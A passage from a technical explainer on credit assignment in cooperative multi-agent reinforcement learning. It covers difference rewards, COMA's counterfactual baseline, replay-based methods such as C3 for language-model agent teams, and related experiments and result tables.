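The shared reward is perfectly aligned, but in a large team it has very low sensitivity to any one node's action. Making the reward depend only on the node's own action gives perfect sensitivity, but the reward may then be misaligned. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's examples, the team's reward is the product of two nodes' numbers, $xy$. A private reward that depends only on $x$ and favours large values is misaligned whenever $y$ is negative, because increasing $x$ then lowers $xy$.

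The difference reward is aligned because the subtracted term doesn't contain the node's own action. For any two actions $a_i$ and $b_i$, and any fixed actions by the teammates,

$$D_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - D_i(b_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = R(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - R(b_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

This reward is often more sensitive too, because any part of the team's reward that the node can't influence appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because the reward compares the world with one in which the node never existed.

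The default action doesn't affect alignment, but it can greatly affect sensitivity. If the default in the ten-node example is the wrong setting, the subtracted term is −1 in every round, so every node's difference reward is just the shared reward plus 1. A designer who doesn't know the right settings could easily choose this useless default. Wolpert and Tumer note that the default should be chosen to maximise sensitivity, but they set it to zero in their own work for simplicity.

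### The bar problem

Their main experiment is a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, each of 168 agents independently chooses one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with $x$ visitors adds $\alpha x e^{-x/6}$ to the team's reward. This contribution is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. In one version all seven nights count equally ($\alpha = 1$), and in the other only one night counts ($\alpha = 7$ for that night and 0 for the rest).

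Six visitors on each of seven nights would take only 42 agents, but there are 168. If all nights count equally, the best arrangement is therefore to send six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh.

Wolpert and Tumer compared three private rewards:

- an equal share of the reward for the night the agent attended;
- the shared reward, summed over all seven nights;
- the difference reward, with staying at home as the default.

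The agents were plain independent learners. Each kept a running estimate for every night and chose by the softmax rule with a falling temperature, and the learning settings were the same for all three rewards. These are the results, averaged over 50 runs:

| Private reward | Only one night counts | All nights count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | poor, and worse with learning | poor, and worse with learning |
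| Shared reward | best result after 1,250 weeks | best result after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference reward | best result about 5 times sooner | best result more than 30 times sooner |

The equal share fails because it is misaligned. Suppose all nights count and an agent moves from the crowded night to one with six visitors. Its share rises from almost nothing to 0.31, although the new night's total falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Every agent on the crowded night has the same incentive to move, so together they make the good nights worse for everyone. The difference reward for the same move is −0.03, so the agent does better by staying on the crowded night.

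The shared reward gives the right incentive, but one agent's effect on it is tiny. Wolpert and Tumer calculated that the difference reward is about 11 times as sensitive as the shared reward when the agents are spread evenly over seven equal nights. They also varied the number of agents in the one-night version and measured performance after 2,000 weeks. With the shared reward, small groups did well, but performance worsened as the groups grew. Group size had much less effect with the difference reward, and groups using the equal share did badly at every size.

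Difference rewards are unusually easy to compute in the bar problem, because an agent needs to know only how many others came on its own night. Other tasks need more computation. In *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, Lawson and Wolpert simulated randomly wired circuits and tried to make them add or multiply two-bit numbers by adjusting 200 control values, each set by a separate agent. Each agent's difference reward compared the circuit's error rate with the error rate when that agent's control was zero. On average over 1,000 circuits, agents with the shared reward did only marginally better than simulated annealing, a standard search method that makes random changes, while agents with difference rewards did considerably better.

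### When a node also changes what others do

The proof of alignment requires the subtracted term not to depend on the node's action, but it can if teammates react to the node. Wolpert and Tumer built a task to show how badly this can fail. Each leader picks a night, and two followers always go on the same night as their leader. Suppose the team gets 1 if a leader and its followers go on night 1, and 0 if they go on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1.

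Now suppose the default is night 0, but we replace only the leader's choice. If all three went on night 1, we subtract the reward for a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1. This combination can never occur, but the reward function may still assign it a value, say 2. The leader's difference reward is then $1-2=-1$ for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so the leader learns to pick the wrong night.

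The remedy is to replace the followers' choices along with the leader's. Wolpert and Tumer's program identified each agent's followers as the agents whose choices had correlated most strongly with its own over the preceding weeks. In the hardest version of the task, performance deteriorated until the program made this correction in week 500, then quickly rose to the optimum.

### The safe action keeps its advantage

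Even a perfectly aligned difference reward can't make the right action beat a safe one. Alignment means that the node ranks its actions the same way as under the shared reward, for every combination of teammates' actions. The gaps between the actions' average rewards are therefore also the same, whatever mixture of actions the teammates play.

In the ten-node example with the safe setting, suppose that each teammate is right 90% of the time and wrong otherwise. Using the right setting as the default, the averages are:

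| Node's setting | Average shared reward | Average difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.613 | 0 |
| Safe | −0.5 | 0.113 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.387 |

Every average has risen by 0.613. The safe setting still leads by 0.113 because, in the 61% of rounds when a teammate is wrong, a node that plays safe raises the team's reward from −1 to −0.5 and earns the 0.5 difference. The right setting has the higher average only if teammates are right more than 92.6% of the time, the same threshold as before. A different default would shift all three averages by some other amount, but the gaps between them would stay the same.

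The equilibria don't change either. If all ten nodes play safe, no node can raise its difference reward by switching, just as none could raise the shared reward. In the climbing game, with action c as the default and a random partner, the row agent's average difference rewards are −8 for a, −7.33 for b and 0 for c, so the best action, a, still has the lowest average.

Clearer feedback can still change the course of learning, and therefore which equilibrium a team reaches. In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer derive conditions under which difference rewards make optimal actions more likely in cooperative coevolution. But if teammates' errors make the safe action better on average, a difference reward may only help a node learn this sooner.

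Difference rewards remove noise and an optimistic update stops learners from settling on the safe action, but combining the two can make a learner choose wrongly. Difference rewards preserve the ranking of actions by average reward but not by best reward, because the subtracted term varies with the teammates' actions. If the default is the right setting, a node's best difference reward is 0 for playing right and 0.5 for playing safe, so a learner that keeps only its best results would choose safe. If the default is safe, the two values are swapped and the same learner would choose right.

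### COMA's counterfactual baseline

In a task with many steps, an action's effect may show up long after the node takes it, so comparing immediate rewards isn't enough. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, apply the idea to the estimated value of the whole future instead. Their method, COMA, trains a centralised critic, a network that sees the full state and all the nodes' actions and estimates the expected return $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. The nodes need the critic only during training. Each node weights its policy-gradient update by

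$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)),$$

where $\tau_i$ is what node $i$ has observed and done so far. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the critic's value over everything the node might have done, in proportion to how likely it was to do it. This removes the need to choose a default action.

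The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each action the node could have taken. With seven nodes and six actions each, the critic has six outputs instead of 279,936, and one pass through the network is enough to calculate a node's baseline.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Call the baseline $B$. It depends on the state and the teammates' actions but not on the action the node took, so its average contribution is

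$$B \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(b) = B\, \nabla \sum_{b} \pi_i(b) = B\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the last holds because a node's action probabilities always add up to 1. With an accurate critic, COMA therefore follows the same gradient as independent learners on average, but with less noise. It also moves towards the safe setting if that gradient leads there.

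In the ten-node example with two settings, even a perfect critic would help only a little. When every node is right half the time, the noise in a node's gradient estimate is 32 times the average gradient with a constant baseline of −1, and 23 times with COMA's baseline, so the node would need about 500 rounds instead of 1,000 to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. When every node is right 90% of the time, COMA's baseline leaves more noise than the constant one, with a standard deviation of 1.7 compared with 0.53. It removes the noise from rounds in which a teammate failed, but the node still makes a very large correction in the rare rounds when it alone is wrong.

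Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles, in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited field of view. All units share a reward based on damage, kills and victory. To isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, they also trained agents with a centralised critic and an ordinary baseline, the average value of the state. The average win rates over 35 runs were:

| Team | Better of two independent learners | Centralised critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
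|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% |

COMA did best in every battle, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps the ordinary baseline's in all but the five-wraith battle. In all but the five-marine battle, the centralised critic accounts for more of the improvement over independent learning than the counterfactual baseline does. Foerster and colleagues also found that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploring with many agents, not the critic. Dividing credit better doesn't help a team find good joint actions it has never tried.

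### Differencing the reward instead of a learned value

COMA's baseline is only as accurate as its critic, which is hard to train. The critic learns partly from its own estimates of later values, which keep changing as it learns and as the policies change. It also has to estimate the value of actions that the nodes rarely take, because the baseline averages over all of a node's actions.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, therefore apply the subtraction to the reward itself. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates for each step

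$$\Delta R_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b))$$

and weights each action by the discounted sum of these differences from that step onwards. It needs no critic, but it does need to know the reward function. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the reward from the state and the joint action. This is still difficult with many agents, because the number of joint actions is just as large, but the network learns from rewards that the team has actually received instead of from its own changing estimates.

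The tests used teams of three to eight agents on a 10-by-10 grid. In one task, the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With three agents, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good policies. Both struggled with larger teams, though Dr.ReinforceR always did better than COMA. The version given the reward function continued to do well. In the other task, predators earned a reward for keeping a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR did almost as well as the version given the reward function, while COMA did worse than plain independent learners with five or eight predators. Castellini and colleagues tuned every method's learning rates with three agents and kept them for the larger teams, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

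The reward network's prediction errors stayed small in the predator task. In the landmark task, its errors on randomly chosen states and actions grew with team size, which would explain why the method with a learned reward fell behind there.

Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, but the proof fails in tasks with more than one step. The weight on an action includes differences from later steps, and the terms subtracted at those steps depend on states that the action helped to bring about. Suppose a node chooses between two doors. Behind one, the team receives a reward of 1 on the next step whatever anyone does, and behind the other it receives 0. Nothing the node does behind either door changes the reward, so its difference reward there is 0 in both cases, and it gets no credit for choosing the better door.

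The problem is general because, at every later step, the method subtracts the average reward over the node's own policy in the state it has reached. The later differences therefore average to zero however good or bad that state is, and on average the update follows only the immediate reward. This flaw probably doesn't show in the landmark task, because the reward there depends on the agents' distances from the landmarks at every step, so an agent that considers only immediate reward can do well. COMA doesn't have this flaw because it subtracts only at the current step and its critic's estimate includes all later rewards.

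### Combining local rewards through a dependence graph

If the shared reward is a sum of local rewards, adding them up and then trying to separate them again wastes information. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) keep the local rewards separate and work out which ones each agent could have influenced. Their dependence graph has a link from agent A to agent B whenever A can affect B's next state, and the links can change from moment to moment.

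Each agent still learns to maximize the team's total reward, but its update counts another agent's rewards only from the moment its own action could have affected that agent. If A can affect B, and B can then affect C, C's rewards count towards A's action from two steps later. Earlier rewards can't depend on A's action, so including them would add noise to the gradient without changing its average. The method is much the same as learning from the shared reward if every agent can affect every other immediately, and it reduces to learning from local rewards if no agent can affect another.

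When the graph is unknown, Le and Ta estimate it by inferring actions from states. One network predicts A's action from A's state alone. Another also receives B's state before and after the action. If the extra information makes the prediction noticeably more certain, A's action probably affected B, and the method adds a link.

They tested the learned graph on six foraging tasks, in which agents on a grid collect food and some items need several agents at once. The learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, either independently (IPPO) or with a centralised critic (MAPPO). The scores are averages over the middle half of the results:

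| Learner | Local rewards | Shared reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The averages for local rewards hide two opposite results. In the three ordinary foraging tasks, where each agent earned a reward in proportion to its contribution, local rewards consistently beat the shared one. In the other three tasks, every item needed at least two agents, but only the highest-level agent received the reward. The others had no reason to help, and agents with purely local rewards failed to learn in two of these three tasks. The shared reward did not depend on which agent got the credit.

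Purely local rewards can also encourage agents to compete for credit. Le and Ta adapted a set of StarCraft-style battles so that each unit earned a reward for the damage it did, with a large bonus for a kill. They note that this can lead units to "steal" kills from one another. The learned graph brought no overall improvement in these battles. It covers only the effects of an agent's actions, so it can miss cases where an agent's position or condition matters more. It also relies on an agent's surroundings to show which agents can affect it, which fails if a teammate can suddenly arrive from out of view. If the graph misses a link to a teammate, the agent ignores how its actions affect that teammate.

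*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also keeps a separate reward for each agent. It leaves the learning method fixed, and measures and revises how the reward program divides credit.

These approaches need a reward that can be divided meaningfully among the agents. Le and Ta suggest splitting the reward evenly when it can't be attributed, but that turns the method back into ordinary learning from a shared reward. The reward in the ten-node example can't be attributed, because a failure belongs to no particular node and every node's setting can affect the outcome at once.

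## Replaying the task with one agent's decision changed

COMA's baseline comes from a critic that predicts the reward the team would have received if one node had acted differently, but nobody checks that prediction against what would have happened. If the designer can restore the system to its state before the decision, the team can change that one action, let the task continue, and record the reward. The result of a single run still depends on chance, but the average over many runs approaches the true value of the alternative without a learned model.

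A simulator that can save and reload its state can replay a task with one agent's decision changed. Real traffic can't be replayed this way because no one can return the cars to their starting positions. Teams of language-model agents, a newer case, work by passing text. One agent might write a plan, another solve the problem from the plan, and another check the answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that if a log holds everything that affects what the later agents do, the log is the complete state of the team. Replacing a message and deleting everything after it then restarts the team from that point.

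### Removing an agent, averaging over groups and replacing a decision

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for several operations that can give different answers about the same failure. In the ten-node example with two settings, if nodes 9 and 10 are wrong and the other eight are right, all ten receive −1.

Replaying the task without an agent gives that agent a difference reward, with absence as the default action. If an absent node counts as correct, nodes 9 and 10 both get 0 again, because removing either one leaves the other's error in place.

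The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's effect over every group of teammates it could have joined. If $v(S)$ is the reward when only the agents in group $S$ take part, agent $i$'s credit is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With these weights, an agent's credit is the average change in reward when it joins the group, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the example, $v(S)$ is −1 if the group contains node 9 or node 10, and 0 otherwise. When node 9 joins, the reward drops from 0 to −1 if node 10 hasn't joined yet, and otherwise stays the same. Node 9 joins before node 10 in half of the possible orders, so its credit is −1/2. Node 10 also gets −1/2, the other eight get 0, and the credits add up to the team's reward of −1.

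Using Shapley credit would speed up learning a great deal. When every node chooses at random, a wrong setting lowers a node's Shapley credit by 0.2 on average, compared with 1/512 under the shared reward. But the calculation assigns the right setting to absent nodes, so whoever runs it must already know that setting.

An exact Shapley value also takes many more runs than removal, which needs only one extra run per agent. It requires the reward of every possible group, so $n$ agents need 2<sup>n</sup> runs, or 1,024 for ten agents and about a million for twenty. Sampling random orders reduces the number of runs. With 100 orders, the error in node 9's credit is typically about 0.05. For a hundred nodes, 100 orders take about 10,000 runs instead of 10<sup>30</sup>.

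Replacement keeps the agent in the team and changes only its decision. Everything before that decision stays fixed, and the agents that act later choose again. Suppose the ten nodes choose in turn and each is right 90% of the time. After eight right settings, the team's expected reward is −0.19. If node 9 then chooses the wrong setting, failure is certain and the expected reward falls to −1, so node 9's credit is −0.81. Node 10 can no longer change the outcome, so its credit is 0.

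| Operation | Credit of node 9 | Credit of node 10 | Runs needed for $n$ agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | $n$ extra |
| Shapley value | −1/2 | −1/2 | 2<sup>n</sup> |
| Replacement | −0.81 | 0 | $n$ × alternatives × repeats |

### How C3 estimates credit

Chen and colleagues' method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), uses replacement. At each point where an agent writes a message, it does the following:

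1. It draws $n$ alternative messages from the agent's current policy, all in reply to the same text.
2. For each alternative $j$, it cuts the log back to that point, inserts the message, and lets the later agents finish the task $c$ times. The average reward is $\hat{Q}_j$.
3. It subtracts the average for the other alternatives:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

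The other alternatives come from the agent's own policy, so their average is an unbiased estimate of what the team could expect before the agent wrote its message. This makes $\hat{A}_j$ an unbiased estimate of the message's advantage, which a policy-gradient method such as PPO can use directly.

In the main experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 draws two plans and four solutions from each plan. Suppose three of the four solutions from the first plan are correct, but only one from the second. C3 credits each plan with its fraction of correct solutions minus the other plan's, so the first plan gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. C3 compares each solution only with the others written from the same plan, so the one wrong solution from the first plan gets −1 and the one correct solution from the second gets +1. Under a shared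 reward, the wrong solution would also have counted against the first plan.

### What removal measures

When a message disappears, the later agents read something they would never see in normal operation. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts every credit at that decision point by the same amount. Suppose an agent writes three plans equally often, and the solver succeeds 30% of the time with no plan at all:

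| Plan | Success rate with the plan | Advantage over the agent's average plan | Credit by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | 60% | 0 | +0.3 |
| C | 40% | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Measuring credit by removing a plan gives even the worst plan positive credit. The extra 0.3 is the value of having a typical plan instead of none. More runs would give a more precise estimate of this extra credit but would not remove it. The plans are still ranked correctly, so the shift matters mainly when comparing credits across agents or across points in the task.

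The shift biases the credit as a measure of a message's worth, but it does less harm in training. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* that subtracting the removal reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged if that reward doesn't depend on what the removed agent wrote. A constant offset cancels out of the average gradient for the same reason that COMA's baseline does, though it can still make individual updates noisier.

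Chen and colleagues also measured the offset on 150 maths problems with a team of three. They examined 52 problems where the first agent's message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternative messages differed in value. The offset averaged only +0.02 on these problems, so removal bias, which exists in theory, nearly averaged out in this test. The middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19, but part of that spread is sampling noise because each value came from a small number of runs.

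### How well replay ranks messages

To compare running continuations with predicting their results, Chen and colleagues trained a critic to score plans, using 400 decision points with four plans each and four continuations per plan. On 100 new decision points, they ran 16 fresh continuations of every plan to get a reference ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. C3, with four continuations per plan, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic had 0.29. Two separate sets of 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score this reference allows.

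The critic was a small text model trained on little data. A better one might do better, but two and four times as much data didn't close the gap. The reason to use a critic is that it needs no runs for a new plan.

The noise in C3's estimates doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message, the variance of $\hat{A}_j$ due to luck is

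$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)}.$$

On six teams with two to ten decision points, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this value. However, the differences that C3 has to detect shrink in longer chains. These are the results for the first agent's message, with four alternatives and four continuations each. The last column is the rank correlation between estimates from two halves of the same continuations:

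| Team | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

On the ten-agent chain, the ranking is practically random. The first agent only restates the problem, so which version it sends makes little difference to the result after nine more agents have worked on it. Given these variances, the signal equals the noise at roughly one continuation per message on the two-agent chain, but at about 65 on the ten-agent chain. Replay removes the critic's error, but detecting a small effect still takes many runs.

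### What C3 gained in training

Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO, using eight runs per problem for each method. MAPPO calculates advantages using a centralised critic. MAGRPO gives both agents the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the average reward over a group of runs on the same problem. The agents could write at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per message. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, C3 reached 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%, averaged over five training runs. C3's gain over MAGRPO was 8.28 points, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were not statistically significant.

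The size of that gain depends on the tight length limit. With 2,048 tokens per message, the untrained model already scored 88.5% on MATH500. C3 raised this to 89.5% and MAPPO to 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% partway through training but fell to 1.9% by the end. Each figure at this limit comes from a single trained model, so a half-point difference between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

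C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting, 120.0 million against 191.9 million. It used fewer tokens because two plans with four solutions each make ten messages, while eight separate two-agent runs make sixteen. In a team of three, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

### When the guarantee fails

"Exact" here means free of systematic error, which requires the replay to restore everything that affects what happens next. The log must include the results of tool calls, the contents of any memory, and the decisions about which agent acts next. The replay can redraw anything that is truly random, but this adds noise. If an agent has changed a live database or sent an email, cutting back the log doesn't undo it, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee in such cases.

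Without a replay, a log may not show whether an agent's decision helped or hurt the team. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives an example in which a hidden coin decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the team succeeds every time. The first action might always work, while the second would have failed whenever the agent chose the first. The reverse might also be true. The effect of choosing the first action is +1/2 in one case and −1/2 in the other, but the two logs are identical. The survey also warns that feeding the same text back into a model is not quite the same as resuming the original computation, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results differ.

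The number of runs is another limit. If a designer divides eight alternatives as evenly as possible among five decision points, some points get only one alternative, and C3 has nothing to compare it with.

Replay doesn't stop a team from settling on a safe action either. It evaluates a decision given the teammates' current behavior. If their errors make the safe setting score better than the right one, C3 correctly assigns the safe setting more credit, and the node learns to choose it.

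### Removal in practice: CCPO and SHARP

Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. To credit the Thinker, CCPO has the Solver answer the question alone and subtracts that reward from the team's. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's result and its own solo result.

With GRPO, an optimiser that compares several runs on the same question, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested. Across all benchmarks and models, it won 13 of 18 comparisons. Some differences were large in both directions. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different optimiser, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The evidence for a benefit is weak,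 because each result comes from a single run and CCPO used extra evaluations that the shared-reward teams didn't get.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers with tools such as web search. It computes each worker's credit by removal, as the team's reward minus the reward with that worker's contribution masked, although the paper presents SHARP as based on Shapley values and gives the full formula. In the ten-node example with two culprits, removal would give each culprit 0 instead of −1/2. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP adds these credits to the shared reward and a small reward for valid tool calls.

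Averaged over four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.56, while MATPO, the best multi-agent method without individual credit, scored 30.81. On MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%. The MuSiQue test set has only 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight more correct answers. Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

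After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Masking the remaining 83% made no measurable difference. Some of those calls were probably useless, but masking can't distinguish them from useful duplicates. If two workers find the same fact, masking either call changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

The credits also depend on the benchmark's answers, as a case in the paper's appendix shows. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly. When the report was masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper classes the worker as harmful, so the benchmark evidently accepted the guess.

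### Estimating credit without extra runs

Replaying is costly if each evaluation needs a slow test or a human judge. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, return to prediction, but with a much simpler model than a critic. COSAC is for agents that act in a fixed order. It takes one batch of ordinary runs and fits the team's reward as a sum with one term per agent:

$$\hat{f}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_k \hat{\varphi}_k(a_k).$$

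A single regression fits all the terms. To credit an agent, COSAC samples hypothetical continuations from the later agents' policies and scores them with $\hat{f}$, so the credit includes the agent's influence on those who act after it. This takes more computation by the agents' models but no further task runs or rewards.

The method suits the version of the ten-node game in which the reward counts the errors, because that reward is a sum of the nodes' separate effects. With no other noise, eleven suitably varied rounds would be enough to work out every node's effect. Under the all-or-nothing penalty, the best-fitting sum assigns only 1/512 to each right setting when the nodes play at random, so the signal is as weak as before.

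Deshmukh and colleagues can add terms for pairs of agents to COSAC. They tested this with two agents that each choose one of four numbered actions and receive +1 if both numbers are odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. With one term per agent, COSAC had a normalised regret (a measure of the reward lost during learning) of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for the plain shared reward. Adding terms for pairs reduced it to 0.084. The all-or-nothing penalty would need terms for all ten nodes at once, one for each of the 1,024 joint actions.

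In a simulated task with rewards of both kinds, they gave every method the same number of reward evaluations. These are the average regrets:

| Agents | Shared reward | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

C3 did worst at every team size, although it assigned credit more accurately than the shared reward did. It used many of its evaluations on replays, which left fewer for learning. In their experiments, by contrast, Chen and colleagues used the same eight outcomes to credit both the plans and the solutions, so C3 needed no more evaluations than the other methods. Reusing outcomes this way is harder in a long chain of agents, because even two alternatives per agent lead to 1,024 final outcomes for ten agents.

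Four language-model agents answering science questions learned faster with COSAC than with the shared reward or C3. On coding tasks, COSAC cut the reward lost during training by 61% compared with the shared reward. That result was borderline ($p = 0.051$), and one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain.

### A case where the shared reward did better

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained four agents to describe chest X-rays. Three agents each cover one region (the left side, the right side or the centre), and an integrating agent combines their texts into the final report. All four learn from the same reward, which measures how well the report matches a radiologist's.

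They also tried removal. For each regional agent, they deleted its text, had the integrating agent write the report again, and used the drop in reward as that agent's credit. The integrating agent kept the full shared reward. On both test collections, removal scored lower on all seven measures. These are the three clinical ones:

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR, shared | MIMIC-CXR, removal | IU X-ray, shared | IU X-ray, removal |
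|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and how they relate (RadGraph) | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Presence of common conditions (CheXbert) | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| Overall clinical correctness (GREEN) | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

Baba and colleagues explain that the integrating agent never works with a missing text in normal use. The drop in reward therefore reflects both what the regional agent contributed and how well the integrating agent handles the gap. A constant offset would not change the average gradient, so the damage more likely comes from noise, since each credit now depends on chance variation in two reports instead of one.

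They conclude that in short workflows with fixed roles, the shared reward is sufficient and preferable to noisy removal credits. In their system, each agent writes once, and the prompts already divide the work. The regional agents kept to their roles under the shared reward. On the MIMIC-CXR images, the left-side agent scored 0.214 for findings on the left and 0.011 for findings on the right. The results of the simulated task in *COSAC* are consistent with this, since the shared reward did best with two agents and fell clearly behind only in larger teams.

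The radiology experiment doesn't test replacement, however. C3 would have compared one description of the left lung with others of the same lung, so the integrating agent would always have had a text to work from.

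## Centralised value information during training

Besides replaying a task, researchers can use a simulator to train the nodes with information that they won't have when they act. A learning method can estimate values from the full state of the simulated system and every node's observations and actions. After training, each node keeps only what it needs to act alone, either its own policy or the values of its own actions. Researchers call this approach centralised training with decentralised execution. In the Athens traffic simulation, for example, a value estimate could use the traffic at all nine junctions during training, while each junction would still choose its signals from its own 79 numbers.

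More information doesn't always lead to better choices. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners had the value of every joint action but still did little better than independent learners.

### Averaging joint values or maximising them

A joint-action learner $i$ rates its own action $a_i$ by averaging the joint values over what it expects its teammates to do:

$$\text{EV}(a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \Pr(\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,Q(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

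The same penalties therefore mislead both kinds of learner. In the penalty game, two joint-action learners can settle on b and receive a reward of 2, even though both have learned that matching on a or c gives 10.

Claus and Boutilier therefore tried rating an action by its best case, $\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$. They also tried multiplying this maximum by the estimated probability that the partner plays the matching action, and mixing it in equal parts with the ordinary average. In the climbing game, a row agent with a random partner would rate its actions as follows:

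| Row agent's action | Average | Maximum | Maximum × chance of a match | Half average, half maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 11 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| b | −5.67 | 7 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| c | 1.67 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The maximum ranks the best action first, with or without the chance of a match. The equal mixture still ranks action c first. Both agents would start with action a only if the maximum had more than two thirds of the weight in the mixture.

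Claus and Boutilier tested the rules on the penalty game with $k=-10$. The plain maximum did badly because it can't break the tie between actions a and c. The other two rules take the partner's habits into account, and both led to a joint action worth 10 every time, though the mixture earned more during learning.

Unlike distributed Q-learning, maximising over joint values does not overvalue an action because of lucky rewards. In the partly random climbing game, a joint-action learner values (b, b) at its true average of 7, because it averages over the environment's randomness before maximising over its partner's actions. Action a, whose maximum is 11, therefore ranks higher. The learner still overvalues actions that depend on a teammate that will never do its part, such as a worn-out actuator.

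However, a table of all joint values is impractical for large teams, so most later methods train a neural network to estimate the values. These methods differ in whether the nodes then average the estimated values or maximise them.

### Centralised critics still average

A centralised critic such as COMA's estimates the value of joint actions. In the simplest version, without COMA's baseline, node $i$ follows the gradient

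$$E\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\;Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\right],$$

where $h_i$ is what node $i$ has observed and done so far, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of all nodes' histories. With a decentralised critic, the node's own estimate $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ replaces $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$.

MAPPO, the version of PPO with a centralised critic, uses a simpler critic that estimates only the value $V(s)$ of the current state. Each node maximises

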